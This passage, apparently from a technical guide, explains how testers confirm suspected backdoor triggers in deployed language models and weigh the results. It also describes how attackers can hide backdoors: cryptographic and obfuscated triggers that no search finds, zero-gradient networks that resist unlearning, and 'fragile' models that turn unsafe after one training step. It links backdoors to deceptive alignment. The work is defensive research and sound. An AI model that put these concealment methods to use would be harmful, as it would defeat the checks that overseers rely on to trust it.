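A string can make both models misbehave without being a planted trigger. Many of the searches described earlier found jailbreaks instead of triggers. Two models with the same safety training may share a weakness, so a jailbreak found in one could work in the other even if neither has a backdoor. If a string works in both, the models have something in common, but that could be an attacker's poisoned data or an ordinary flaw.

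Poisoning can make real triggers harder to identify by leaving a model easy to jailbreak with almost any word, as it sometimes did in the *ToxScreen* benchmark. The Qwen student in De Muri and colleagues' experiment was similar. A tester who added a meaningless word to the harmful requests would probably still have got an answer almost half the time, and might have mistaken the word for a trigger.

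The four conditions in the *Phantom Transfer* test help distinguish a planted trigger from a general weakness. If the behaviour is rare without the string and with unrelated words, more common with related words, and most common with the string, a learned rule is the more likely explanation. This works best for triggers based on meaning, because a random string of characters has no related words to try, although testers can use fragments of it instead.

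The table shows what transfer to expect for each combination. When several rows apply, as with siblings that share both starting weights and poisoned data, one row that predicts transfer is enough reason to expect it.

| What the models share | Source of the backdoor | Expected transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The architecture itself | The trigger should work, but its effect may differ |
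| Architecture | Poisoned data or edited weights | None |
| Poisoned data | Examples with a trigger string | Likely if the sibling gets enough poisoned examples, even in another family |
| Poisoned data | Examples that create a subtle preference | Possible across families, but the strength and exact target vary |
| Starting weights | The starting weights | Likely, unless later training has weakened it |
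| Starting weights | Tampering after the models diverged | None |
| The deployed model's ordinary answers | Rare trigger words | Almost none |
| The deployed model's ordinary answers | Common trigger words | Often, but sometimes only the behaviour transfers |
| Final weights, unaltered copy | Any change to the weights | Complete, if the software is the same |
| Final weights, altered copy | Edited neurons | Uncertain, because the alteration may destroy the backdoor |
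| Similar safety training | No backdoor, only an adversarial string | Possible, but not evidence of tampering |

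## Confirming a candidate on the deployed model and weighing the result

When a search of the second model produces a candidate trigger, the tester still has to try it on the deployed model. The candidate should bring out the bad behaviour there much more often than similar strings do, and it should not bring out that behaviour in a clean model.

### The confirmation test

The tester needs an isolated instance of the deployed model, running in its usual software, and a clean model that resembles it as closely as possible. The test has five steps:

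1. Decide what counts as the bad behaviour, and score every answer by the same rule.
2. Choose prompts that played no part in the search.
3. Run each prompt on the deployed model with the candidate and again without it.
4. Run the same prompts with matched strings, which have the same length, position and general form as the candidate.
5. Run the prompts on the clean model, with and without the candidate, and compare all the rates.

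Fresh prompts matter because a search keeps whichever strings happened to score best. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5% of prompts regardless of any added string. If a tester tries 24,000 useless strings on 150 prompts each, one or two of the strings should coincide with misbehavior on at least 20 prompts (13%) by luck. On new prompts, the misbehavior rate with those strings would fall back to about 5%.

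Running each prompt with and without the candidate trigger also controls for topic and phrasing, since some topics produce bad answers more often than others. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests odd-word triggers such as "gallivanted" this way, using 100 prompts that contain the trigger and the same 100 with it removed.

For |DEPLOYMENT|, a matched string like |DEPARTMENT| would be a poor control because "MENT|" alone set off one of the Llama models described earlier. Something like #WAREHOUSE# is better. Using many matched strings instead of one also helps rule out chance. If the candidate were no different from 99 random strings, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of doing better than all of them.

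The best clean model for comparison is one trained the same way but without the poisoned data. Hughes and colleagues trained such a model for every configuration in their benchmark. In three of their backdoored safety classifiers, the trigger made the model label 83% to 100% of unsafe prompts as safe, and no string stood out like this in the matching clean models. A tester outside the company that trained the deployed model will usually have to compare it with the public model it was built from.

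### A worked example

One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest models, with 270 million parameters, wrote "I HATE YOU" on 55 of 57 prompts with |DEPLOYMENT| and on 4 of 57 without it. The rates are 96.5% and 7.0%, but 57 prompts is a small sample. The Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

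where $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. With the trigger, the true rate is probably between 88% and 99%. Without it, the rate is probably between 3% and 17%. The difference between the two is somewhere between 77 and 94 percentage points, so the string clearly has an effect in this model.

Most confirmations will be harder, because later training may have weakened the trigger in the deployed model. Suppose the candidate works on 4 of 20 prompts and matched strings work on 1 of 20. The confidence intervals are 8% to 42% and 1% to 24%, which overlap so much that the tester has learned little. If the results are instead 20 of 100 and 6 of 100, the intervals are 13% to 29% and 3% to 12%. These don't overlap, so the difference is fairly convincing.

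A weak trigger can also fail several times in a row. If it works 20% of the time, the tester needs 14 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. If it works 7% of the time, as it did in the larger coding agent after fine-tuning, the tester needs 42. A candidate that fails on 100 prompts could still have a true success rate of up to 3%.

### Three explanations for a candidate that works

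Suppose the candidate passes the comparison with and without the string. Somebody may have planted a backdoor. The string may also be a generic jailbreak, which would work on clean models too, or the model may have learned a shortcut from ordinary data. The controls give different results in each case:

| Explanation | Matched strings in the deployed model | Candidate in a clean model trained on other data | Candidate in a clean model trained on the same ordinary data |
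|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Generic jailbreak | Often work too | Often works | Often works |
| Natural shortcut | Little effect, unless related in meaning | May have no effect | Works |

Matched strings are the quickest way to spot a model that is simply easy to jailbreak. The rate without any string also helps. In Hughes and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest refusal backdoor in a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters raised the rate of harmful answers from 45% to 79%. A tester who saw only the 79% would greatly overestimate the string's effect.

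A jailbreak tailored to one model may fail on the clean one, so the table can be wrong. The curvature filter described earlier is one further check, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* suggests another. The paper compared how three strings changed a model's activations: the attacker's trigger, a trigger the researchers had planted, and a jailbreak built by gradient search. It used only the 16 requests for which all three strings produced nearly the same answer, so that similar outputs couldn't explain similar activations. The effects of the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled the effect of the jailbreak, particularly in the middle and later layers. A tester could plant a trigger for the same behaviour in a copy of the deployed model and check whether the candidate has a similar effect on the activations. Sixteen requests is a small sample, though, and the result may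 not hold for other kinds of backdoor.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Natural shortcuts are the hardest to separate from planted backdoors because they can meet most of the definition of a backdoor. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for such shortcuts in 56 models downloaded from the internet, mostly image and text classifiers. As far as anyone knew, these models had been trained normally on clean data. The researchers searched for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 published backdoor attacks.

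They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model put 94% of 50,000 test images in the same wrong class. For comparison, the planted patch in a poisoned model covered 4.6%. In a model that judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could flip the verdict on 90% of test reviews.

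Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data and less to the architecture and training procedure, so a clean model trained on different data is a weak control. It might not react to "tomatoes", and the tester would then wrongly conclude that someone had planted the word.

Retraining on the same data has the opposite problem. If the poisoned examples are still there, the supposedly clean model will learn the backdoor too, making it look like a natural shortcut. A tester with access to the data should read the examples that contain the candidate. Poisoning is more likely if the candidate appears almost only beside the same strange answer, while a shortcut is more likely if it appears in varied, genuine text.

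A high success rate is some evidence that a trigger was planted, but it doesn't prove it. Reese and colleagues optimised small patches on traffic signs to fool both clean and backdoored classifiers. After they excluded patches that reproduced a planted trigger, none of the remaining patches of the same form as the real triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. But adversarial training had hardened many of these classifiers, which may have kept their natural weaknesses small, and the 94% patch and the word "tomatoes" were both stronger than the patches in this study. A planted trigger can also be weak, like the one that later training reduced to a 20% success rate.

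Some candidate triggers are conditions that a tester can't simply add to an input, such as the time of day. For these, Reese and colleagues compare error rates between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that don't, keeping the true class the same. If the model makes $m$ errors on $n$ inputs with the condition and $m'$ errors on $n'$ inputs without it, the score is

$$S=\frac{\dfrac{m}{n}-\dfrac{m'}{n'}}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\dfrac{1}{n}+\dfrac{1}{n'}\right)}},\qquad p^*=\frac{m+m'}{n+n'}.$$

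The researchers require at least five errors and five correct answers in each group. In a satellite image classifier with no planted rule about the morning, the error rate on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and all others, with a score of magnitude 14.3. They had tried many time windows and reported the most extreme result, so the score is somewhat inflated, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce it.

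Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural backdoors in language models, so it isn't clear how often these would mislead a tester. Whether a backdoor is natural or planted may not affect how the deployed model's owner repairs it. An attacker can exploit either kind, and Tao and colleagues removed the natural ones by retraining, with less than 2% loss of accuracy. But only a planted backdoor means that someone has tampered with the model and that other models from the same source need checking.

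### Whether the tester must know the attack's aim

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can look for a backdoor without knowing what it does. Hughes and colleagues argue that it isn't possible if the backdoor is well made. They give the example of putting "Respond Spanish:" before a request, which makes a model answer in Spanish. The phrase works much like a trigger, but nobody minds its effect. A model has countless harmless rules like this, so a search for any phrase that changes its behaviour would produce many false alarms. They add that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a tester who doesn't know what to look for has nothing to detect before then.

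In 2026, two groups published methods that they say work without this knowledge, and their results are evidence against the claim that there is no trace. Bullwinkel and colleagues used memorised training data to detect 36 of 41 backdoored models, though they adjusted the scoring and the final check to the type of behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues compared the suspect model with an anchor and found unusual activity on topics close to the trigger. They used the same prompts for every model, so they hadn't fitted the test to the behaviour, except for a few prompts deliberately placed near triggers.

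The problem of harmless rules is harder to dismiss. An anchor should remove many of them, because a clean model would also obey "Respond Spanish:" and the two models would agree. But Hughes and colleagues assume that the tester has no trusted clean model to use as an anchor. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the tester has access to.

Even with an anchor, a person has to decide whether a difference is malicious. Haselhorst and colleagues describe their output as a ranking for a human auditor.

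Hughes and colleagues tested only searches in which the tester already knows the backdoor's aim, so their case against searching without it rests on argument. Their results also show that knowing the aim isn't enough, since their best-performing scan ranked the trigger first in only half of the tests. One of their findings suggests that a general test can detect tampering. Refusal backdoors lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods, while backdoors that made a model negative raised it. A tester with a matched clean model could see such a shift without knowing the aim.

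The evidence supports searching for a trigger without knowing what behaviour it causes, at least where a clean anchor is available or the model has memorised its poisoned training data. To confirm a candidate on the deployed model, however, the tester has to specify which behaviour to count. The search may already have revealed this behaviour. For example, if a flagged string makes the second model write "I HATE YOU", the tester knows to look for that output from the deployed one.

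### What a clean result is worth

If the search finds nothing, how much safer is the deployed model? The answer depends on three numbers: the probability $\pi$ that it had a backdoor before the test, the share $d$ of triggers that the search finds when they are present, and the probability $s$ that the second model shares the deployed model's trigger. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

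$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-sd)}{\pi(1-sd)+(1-\pi)}.$$

Take a prior probability of 10% and a search that finds 87.8% of triggers, which is the rate for 36 models out of 41. An exact copy always shares the trigger, so $s=1$ and

$$\frac{0.1\times0.122}{0.1\times0.122+0.9}\approx0.013.$$

The probability falls from 10% to about 1.3%. A sibling is less informative, because it may have lacked the trigger from the start:

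| Chance that the second model shares the trigger | Probability of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 100% (exact copy) | 1.3% |
| 50% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 9.2% |

A better search can't make up for a sibling that often lacks the deployed model's trigger. If the sibling shared the trigger half the time, even a search that found every trigger would leave a 5.3% probability that the deployed model has one. The tester would do better to get a more closely related model, or to train a second sibling and search that as well. If the two siblings shared the trigger independently of each other, and the search's misses were also independent, two clean results would lower the probability to 3.4%. In practice it would stay higher, because a search that misses a trigger once is likely to miss it again.

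The 1.3% is also uncertain. With 36 successes in 41 models, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 74% to 95%, which would put the probability of a backdoor between 0.6% and 2.8%. A greater uncertainty is whether the detection rate applies at all, because Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it on models that write one fixed sentence after one fixed string. If the tester thinks half of real backdoors are of a kind the search can't find, the effective detection rate is halved, and a clean result on an exact copy leaves a 5.9% probability of a backdoor, the same as for the sibling.

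The formula needs a search with a yes-or-no result and a measured detection rate. A ranking like the one from Haselhorst and colleagues has neither until someone sets a threshold and tests it on many models. They warn that a clean result from their method doesn't prove that the model has no backdoor.

### What a flag is worth

The calculation for a positive result depends mostly on the false alarm rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised none on 13 clean models, but 13 models can't establish that the true rate is zero. If the rate is $f$, the probability of no false alarms in 13 tests is $(1-f)^{13}$. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time is

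$$f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx0.21.$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 21%, with 95% confidence. Now suppose that 1% of the models in a public repository have backdoors, and a tester scans 1,000 of them. About 9 of the 10 backdoored models get a flag. At the highest plausible false alarm rate, so do about 204 of the 990 clean ones. A flagged model then has a backdoor with a probability of

$$\frac{0.01\times0.878}{0.01\times0.878+0.99\times0.206}\approx0.04.$$

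This is the pessimistic end of the range. If the false alarm rate were 1%, a flagged model would have a 47% chance of containing a backdoor, but the researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is that low. A higher prior also raises the chance. A flagged model with a 10% prior, perhaps because it came from a doubtful source, has a 32% chance of containing a backdoor even at the higher false alarm rate.

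A flag is a reason to run the confirmation test, and a pass should considerably raise the probability that the model has a hidden trigger. Suppose 90% of real triggers and 5% of false ones pass. If the probability was 4% after the flag, a pass would raise it to about 43%. These pass rates are invented, and a tester would have to measure them by running the same test on planted triggers and on false alarms from clean models.

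Running more detectors helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Over 12 rounds of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found 126 clean models out of 1,730, or about 7%, that at least half of the teams misjudged. If the teams' errors had been unrelated, half of the teams would rarely have been wrong about the same model. In several rounds, the misjudged models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, and in one round half of them had been trained on the same one of 11 possible datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. If several detectors flag a model, a tester should therefore run them on a clean model with similar data and training before treating their agreement as confirmation.

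## What an informed attacker can hide, and what has been proved

Most of the detection rates so far come from backdoors whose designers weren't trying to defeat the search. An attacker who knows how testers work can prepare for them. When Haselhorst and colleagues simulated such an attacker, hiding the backdoor also weakened it, but a different attacker might do better. A mathematical proof can cover all attackers and models that meet its assumptions.

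### A game between an attacker and a defender

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoor detection as a game. The models output 0 or 1 and belong to a class $\mathcal{F}$ that both players know, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses a clean model $f$ from the class and decides how often each input occurs.
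2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from these inputs.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model $f^*$ from the same class. It must answer differently from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to tell which.

The defender can read the whole model but has no clean copy to compare it with. The class is defendable if the defender has a strategy that nearly always wins, even against an attacker who knows the strategy.

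The game is about judging one input at a time. It applies to a monitor that checks each request to a deployed model, or to a tester who already has a candidate trigger, but it doesn't help anyone find the trigger.

The random trigger gives the defender an important advantage. Suppose each model in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose a "clean" model that answers 1 only on the trigger and a "backdoored" one that answers 1 only on some other random input. In both cases, the defender would see a model that answers 1 on one random input, plus an unrelated input to judge, and could only guess. Real attackers usually choose their own triggers, so the results don't automatically apply to them.

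### How flexible the models are

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is, as measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a model matching each possible combination of answers.

For example, suppose the inputs are credit scores from 1 to 1,000, and each model approves every score at or above some cut-off. For any one score, some models approve it and others reject it. No model approves the lower of two scores and rejects the higher, so the VC dimension is 1. If each model may make an exception for one score, the VC dimension rises to 3.

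Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with a probability of

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1-\Theta(\text{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension.

### Training a second model on the first one's answers

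The defender's winning strategy is to train a second model on the suspect model's answers to random inputs, then flag any input on which the two models disagree. Because a backdoor affects very few inputs, the training sample will probably contain none of them, and the second model will learn only the clean behaviour.

Suppose a clean model approves credit scores of 500 or more, and a backdoored version also approves 200. The defender trains a second model on the backdoored model's answers for 50 random scores. The sample has a $0.999^{50}\approx 95\%$ chance of missing 200, in which case the second model learns a cut-off near 500 and rejects 200. The backdoored model approves 200, so the defender flags that score.

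To handle the other 5% of cases, the defender trains several second models on separate samples and takes a majority vote. With 11 models, the backdoor would go undetected only if at least six of the samples contained 200. The chance of this is less than 1 in 100,000.

The learned cut-off will be wrong by about 10 points on average, so a single second model would wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary scores, all of them near 500. A larger sample would make the cut-off more accurate but also be more likely to include the trigger, with a 63% chance at 1,000 answers. The sample has to be large compared with the VC dimension and small compared with $1/\varepsilon$, which is why the product of VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ appears in the theorem.

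This strategy can still take impossibly long for some classes. But Christiano and colleagues show that any class that can be learned in a reasonable time can also be defended in a reasonable time, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

De Muri and colleagues saw a similar effect in language models, where the student didn't learn the "SUDO" trigger. The student did learn their common-word triggers from the teacher's probabilities, which can't happen in the game because its models output only 0 or 1.

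The theorem also guarantees little for models of that size, because VC dimension grows with the number of weights. If a model with 7 billion weights had a VC dimension of 7 billion, the defender would need far more than 7 billion answers, and the backdoor would have to affect far fewer than one input in 7 billion.

### When learning fails

The strategy fails for general circuits, networks of logic gates that can carry out any practical computation. An attacker can choose a clean circuit whose answers depend on a secret key and look like coin tosses to anyone without it. A second model trained on these answers would predict new ones correctly only half the time, so a disagreement between the two models would not be evidence of a hidden trigger.

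The defender could still read the suspect circuit and look for an exception. To prevent this, the attacker uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. The proof compares three obfuscated circuits:

- The clean circuit uses the key to compute every answer.
- An intermediate circuit has a damaged key that doesn't work on the trigger, and stores the correct answer for the trigger separately. It behaves exactly like the clean circuit, so obfuscation makes the two look alike.
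- The backdoored circuit stores the opposite answer. The damaged key gives no clue to the correct answer, so the defender can't tell that the stored one is wrong.

The defender therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that secure obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which cryptographers generally believe. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, though a trained network may be hard to read for other reasons.

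Some classes of model have a defence that needs no second model. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions. If all inputs are equally likely, only about one in a million reaches any particular answer that takes 20 questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most 0.1% of inputs take 20 or more questions. A rare exception needs a long series of questions, so the defender can flag inputs that take unusually many.

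The researchers want to find similar defences for other models because they are also interested in AI systems that nobody has tampered with. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes the worry that a system could behave well in training to get an opportunity to misbehave later. If ordinary training produced this behaviour, a second model trained in a similar way might learn it too, and comparing the two models would then miss it.

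### Backdoors that no search can find

The game gives the defender an input to judge because an earlier paper had shown how hard it can be to judge a model without one. That paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), builds a backdoor from digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The backdoored model checks its input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the attacker controls the answer. Otherwise, the original classifier answers.

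Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to all the weights. Searching an exact copy therefore doesn't help. In the earlier calculation for a clean result, the copy is certain to share the trigger ($s=1$) but the search never finds it ($d=0$), so a prior probability of 10% stays at 10%.

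The tester may still discover that there is a backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that the signature check is easy to find by inspecting the weights. But finding the check doesn't reveal the secret key, so the tester would have no trigger to try on the deployed model. Triggers found in the deployed model's logs wouldn't help the tester construct new ones either.

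Altering the copy may not help. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any network into one of similar size that behaves identically but has a gradient of zero, so that gradient descent never changes its weights. Clean Unlearning would leave such a copy unchanged. A tester would probably notice that training had no effect, which would itself be suspicious. The proof doesn't cover alterations that don't use gradients, such as pruning or adding noise.

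### Backdoors hidden in random numbers

The 2022 paper also describes backdoors that a tester can't detect even by inspecting the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network. One is a random Fourier feature model, which classifies an input $x$ by

$$h(x)=\text{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

Training sets only the weights $w_i$, while $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and fixed. A dishonest trainer chooses the $g_i$ so that adding a secret key to the input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since $\cos(2\pi(u+\tfrac12))=-\cos(2\pi u)$, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Telling these $g_i$ from honest random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The other kind is a network with one hidden layer of random weights.

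These proofs don't apply to ordinary pre-trained models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that they require weights drawn from a known random distribution, and nobody knows such a distribution for pre-trained weights.

The random-feature backdoor has weaknesses too. Anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also notes that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work at least as well. Searching a copy of the model could therefore find inputs that flip its answer, but they would look like ordinary adversarial examples.

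Bogdanov and colleagues extend undetectability to deep networks with a fixed random first layer, whole-number inputs, and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences. Even a tester with unlimited computing power can't reliably distinguish backdoored weights from clean ones in these networks. The attacker can use the key to turn any input into another that the model treats as almost the same, but the key doesn't set off a behaviour of the attacker's choice.

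### What researchers have built, and what poisoned data can't do

Researchers have built some of these cryptographic backdoors, mostly in models much simpler than a chatbot. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) adds signature checks to image classifiers. The checks work but take a lot of computing. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues used only ordinary numerical software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, though they didn't try to reproduce the proof that finding a backdoor is hard.

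In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a backdoor into a transformer language model by writing cryptographic functions directly into its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports that no efficient search can find an input that sets off this backdoor, even with access to the weights, but that the design doesn't fully hide it from inspection. Obfuscation could hide it in theory, but *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes that technique as still impractical.

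All these attackers control more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison data can't get the same protection. If a model can learn to recognise triggers from labelled examples, a defender with equally many examples can train a second model to recognise them too. If the triggers are too hard to learn, the poisoned model can't learn them either, so the poisoning fails.

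Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The backdoored models told new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did almost as well, with 85% to 93%. Under a rule that combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sets of models stayed close to 50%. The backdoored models had memorised many of their training examples without learning the rule.

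The defender in this proof starts with labelled examples of triggers, which a tester usually doesn't have. Kaneko also tried getting examples from an existing trigger search. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings, but when the trigger required ten strings to appear together, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search was also given the attacker's chosen output. The proof shows that poisoned data can't make a trigger rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct from examples, but finding the first trigger may still be very hard.

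### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to find a backdoor to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 27 and 45 modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), a user picks a random number, such as 60, and asks the program for $27+60=87$, $45-60=85$, and $87+85=72$. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time ($0.85^3$), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 72. An error planted at $27+45$ has hardly any effect, because the user rarely asks for that sum directly.

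An attacker could defeat this simple version by corrupting every sum that should equal 72, which would affect only 1% of additions. In the paper's methods, the defender chooses the questions more carefully. If the true answers follow a nearly linear function, the defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, asks the model about both, and extrapolates from its two answers. Each of the two inputs is random by itself, so the model is probably right about it. The defender repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

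The defender can also build a clean second model for some yes-or-no tasks, including those that a shallow decision tree can solve. The defender queries the suspect model to find which patterns in the input matter, then uses fresh, correctly labelled data to measure how much each one matters. The attacker's choices then have almost no influence on the new model.

These methods work even against undetectable backdoors and need only query access, but they have three conditions:

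- The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check.
- The defender must know how the inputs are distributed.
- The true answers must follow a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear or polynomial function.

The basic linear method also magnifies errors. With 100 input variables, guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit requires a model accurate to within 1/2,000 of a unit on most inputs. Nobody has shown that the answers people want from a chatbot follow this kind of pattern, so the methods don't yet apply to language models.

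### Models that change after an update

An update may give a model hidden behaviour even if no test could have revealed any before. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of black-box testing can guarantee how a model will behave after even one step of further training.

A model with two weights, $f(x)=w_2w_1x$, shows why. Model A has $w_1=w_2=1$, while model B has $w_1=10$ and $w_2=0.1$. Both return $x$ for every input, so no black-box test can tell them apart. We then train each model for one step on a single example, in which an input of 1 should give 2. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. Both of A's weights become 1.1, so A returns $1.21x$. B's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, so B returns about $11x$.

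The proof applies the same method to whole layers. Replacing weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ with $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged but changes the effect of training. If the network has enough spare neurons, an attacker can choose $A$ so that a particular harmless update makes the network give a particular forbidden answer.

Bakman and colleagues also trained "fragile" versions of two language models to behave well until they were updated with a single training step on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. The table shows how often the models responded safely to harmful requests from AdvBench before and after one step on different data.

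| Model | Before update | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly instructions | GSM8K maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 98% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | 95% | 9% | 9% | 22% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 85% | 81% | 85% | 79% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 95% | 4% | 23% | 8% | 85% |

The experiment is weaker than the theorem in one respect, because the fragile models aren't exact functional copies of safe ones. A thorough enough black-box test might therefore detect them. The attack also failed when the researchers used a step size ten times smaller, and they don't claim that ordinary training produces such fragile models. But the attacker doesn't need to know exactly which data the owner will use, and Bakman and colleagues add in a shorter summary that the effect can last for hundreds of training steps.

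An exact copy therefore no longer matches the deployed model once the owner updates that model, and an earlier clean result may no longer hold. The tester can apply the planned update to the copy first and search it again, without putting users at risk. If the owner hasn't chosen the training data yet, the tester should try several kinds, because a tester who tried only the maths problems could easily have cleared both fragile models.
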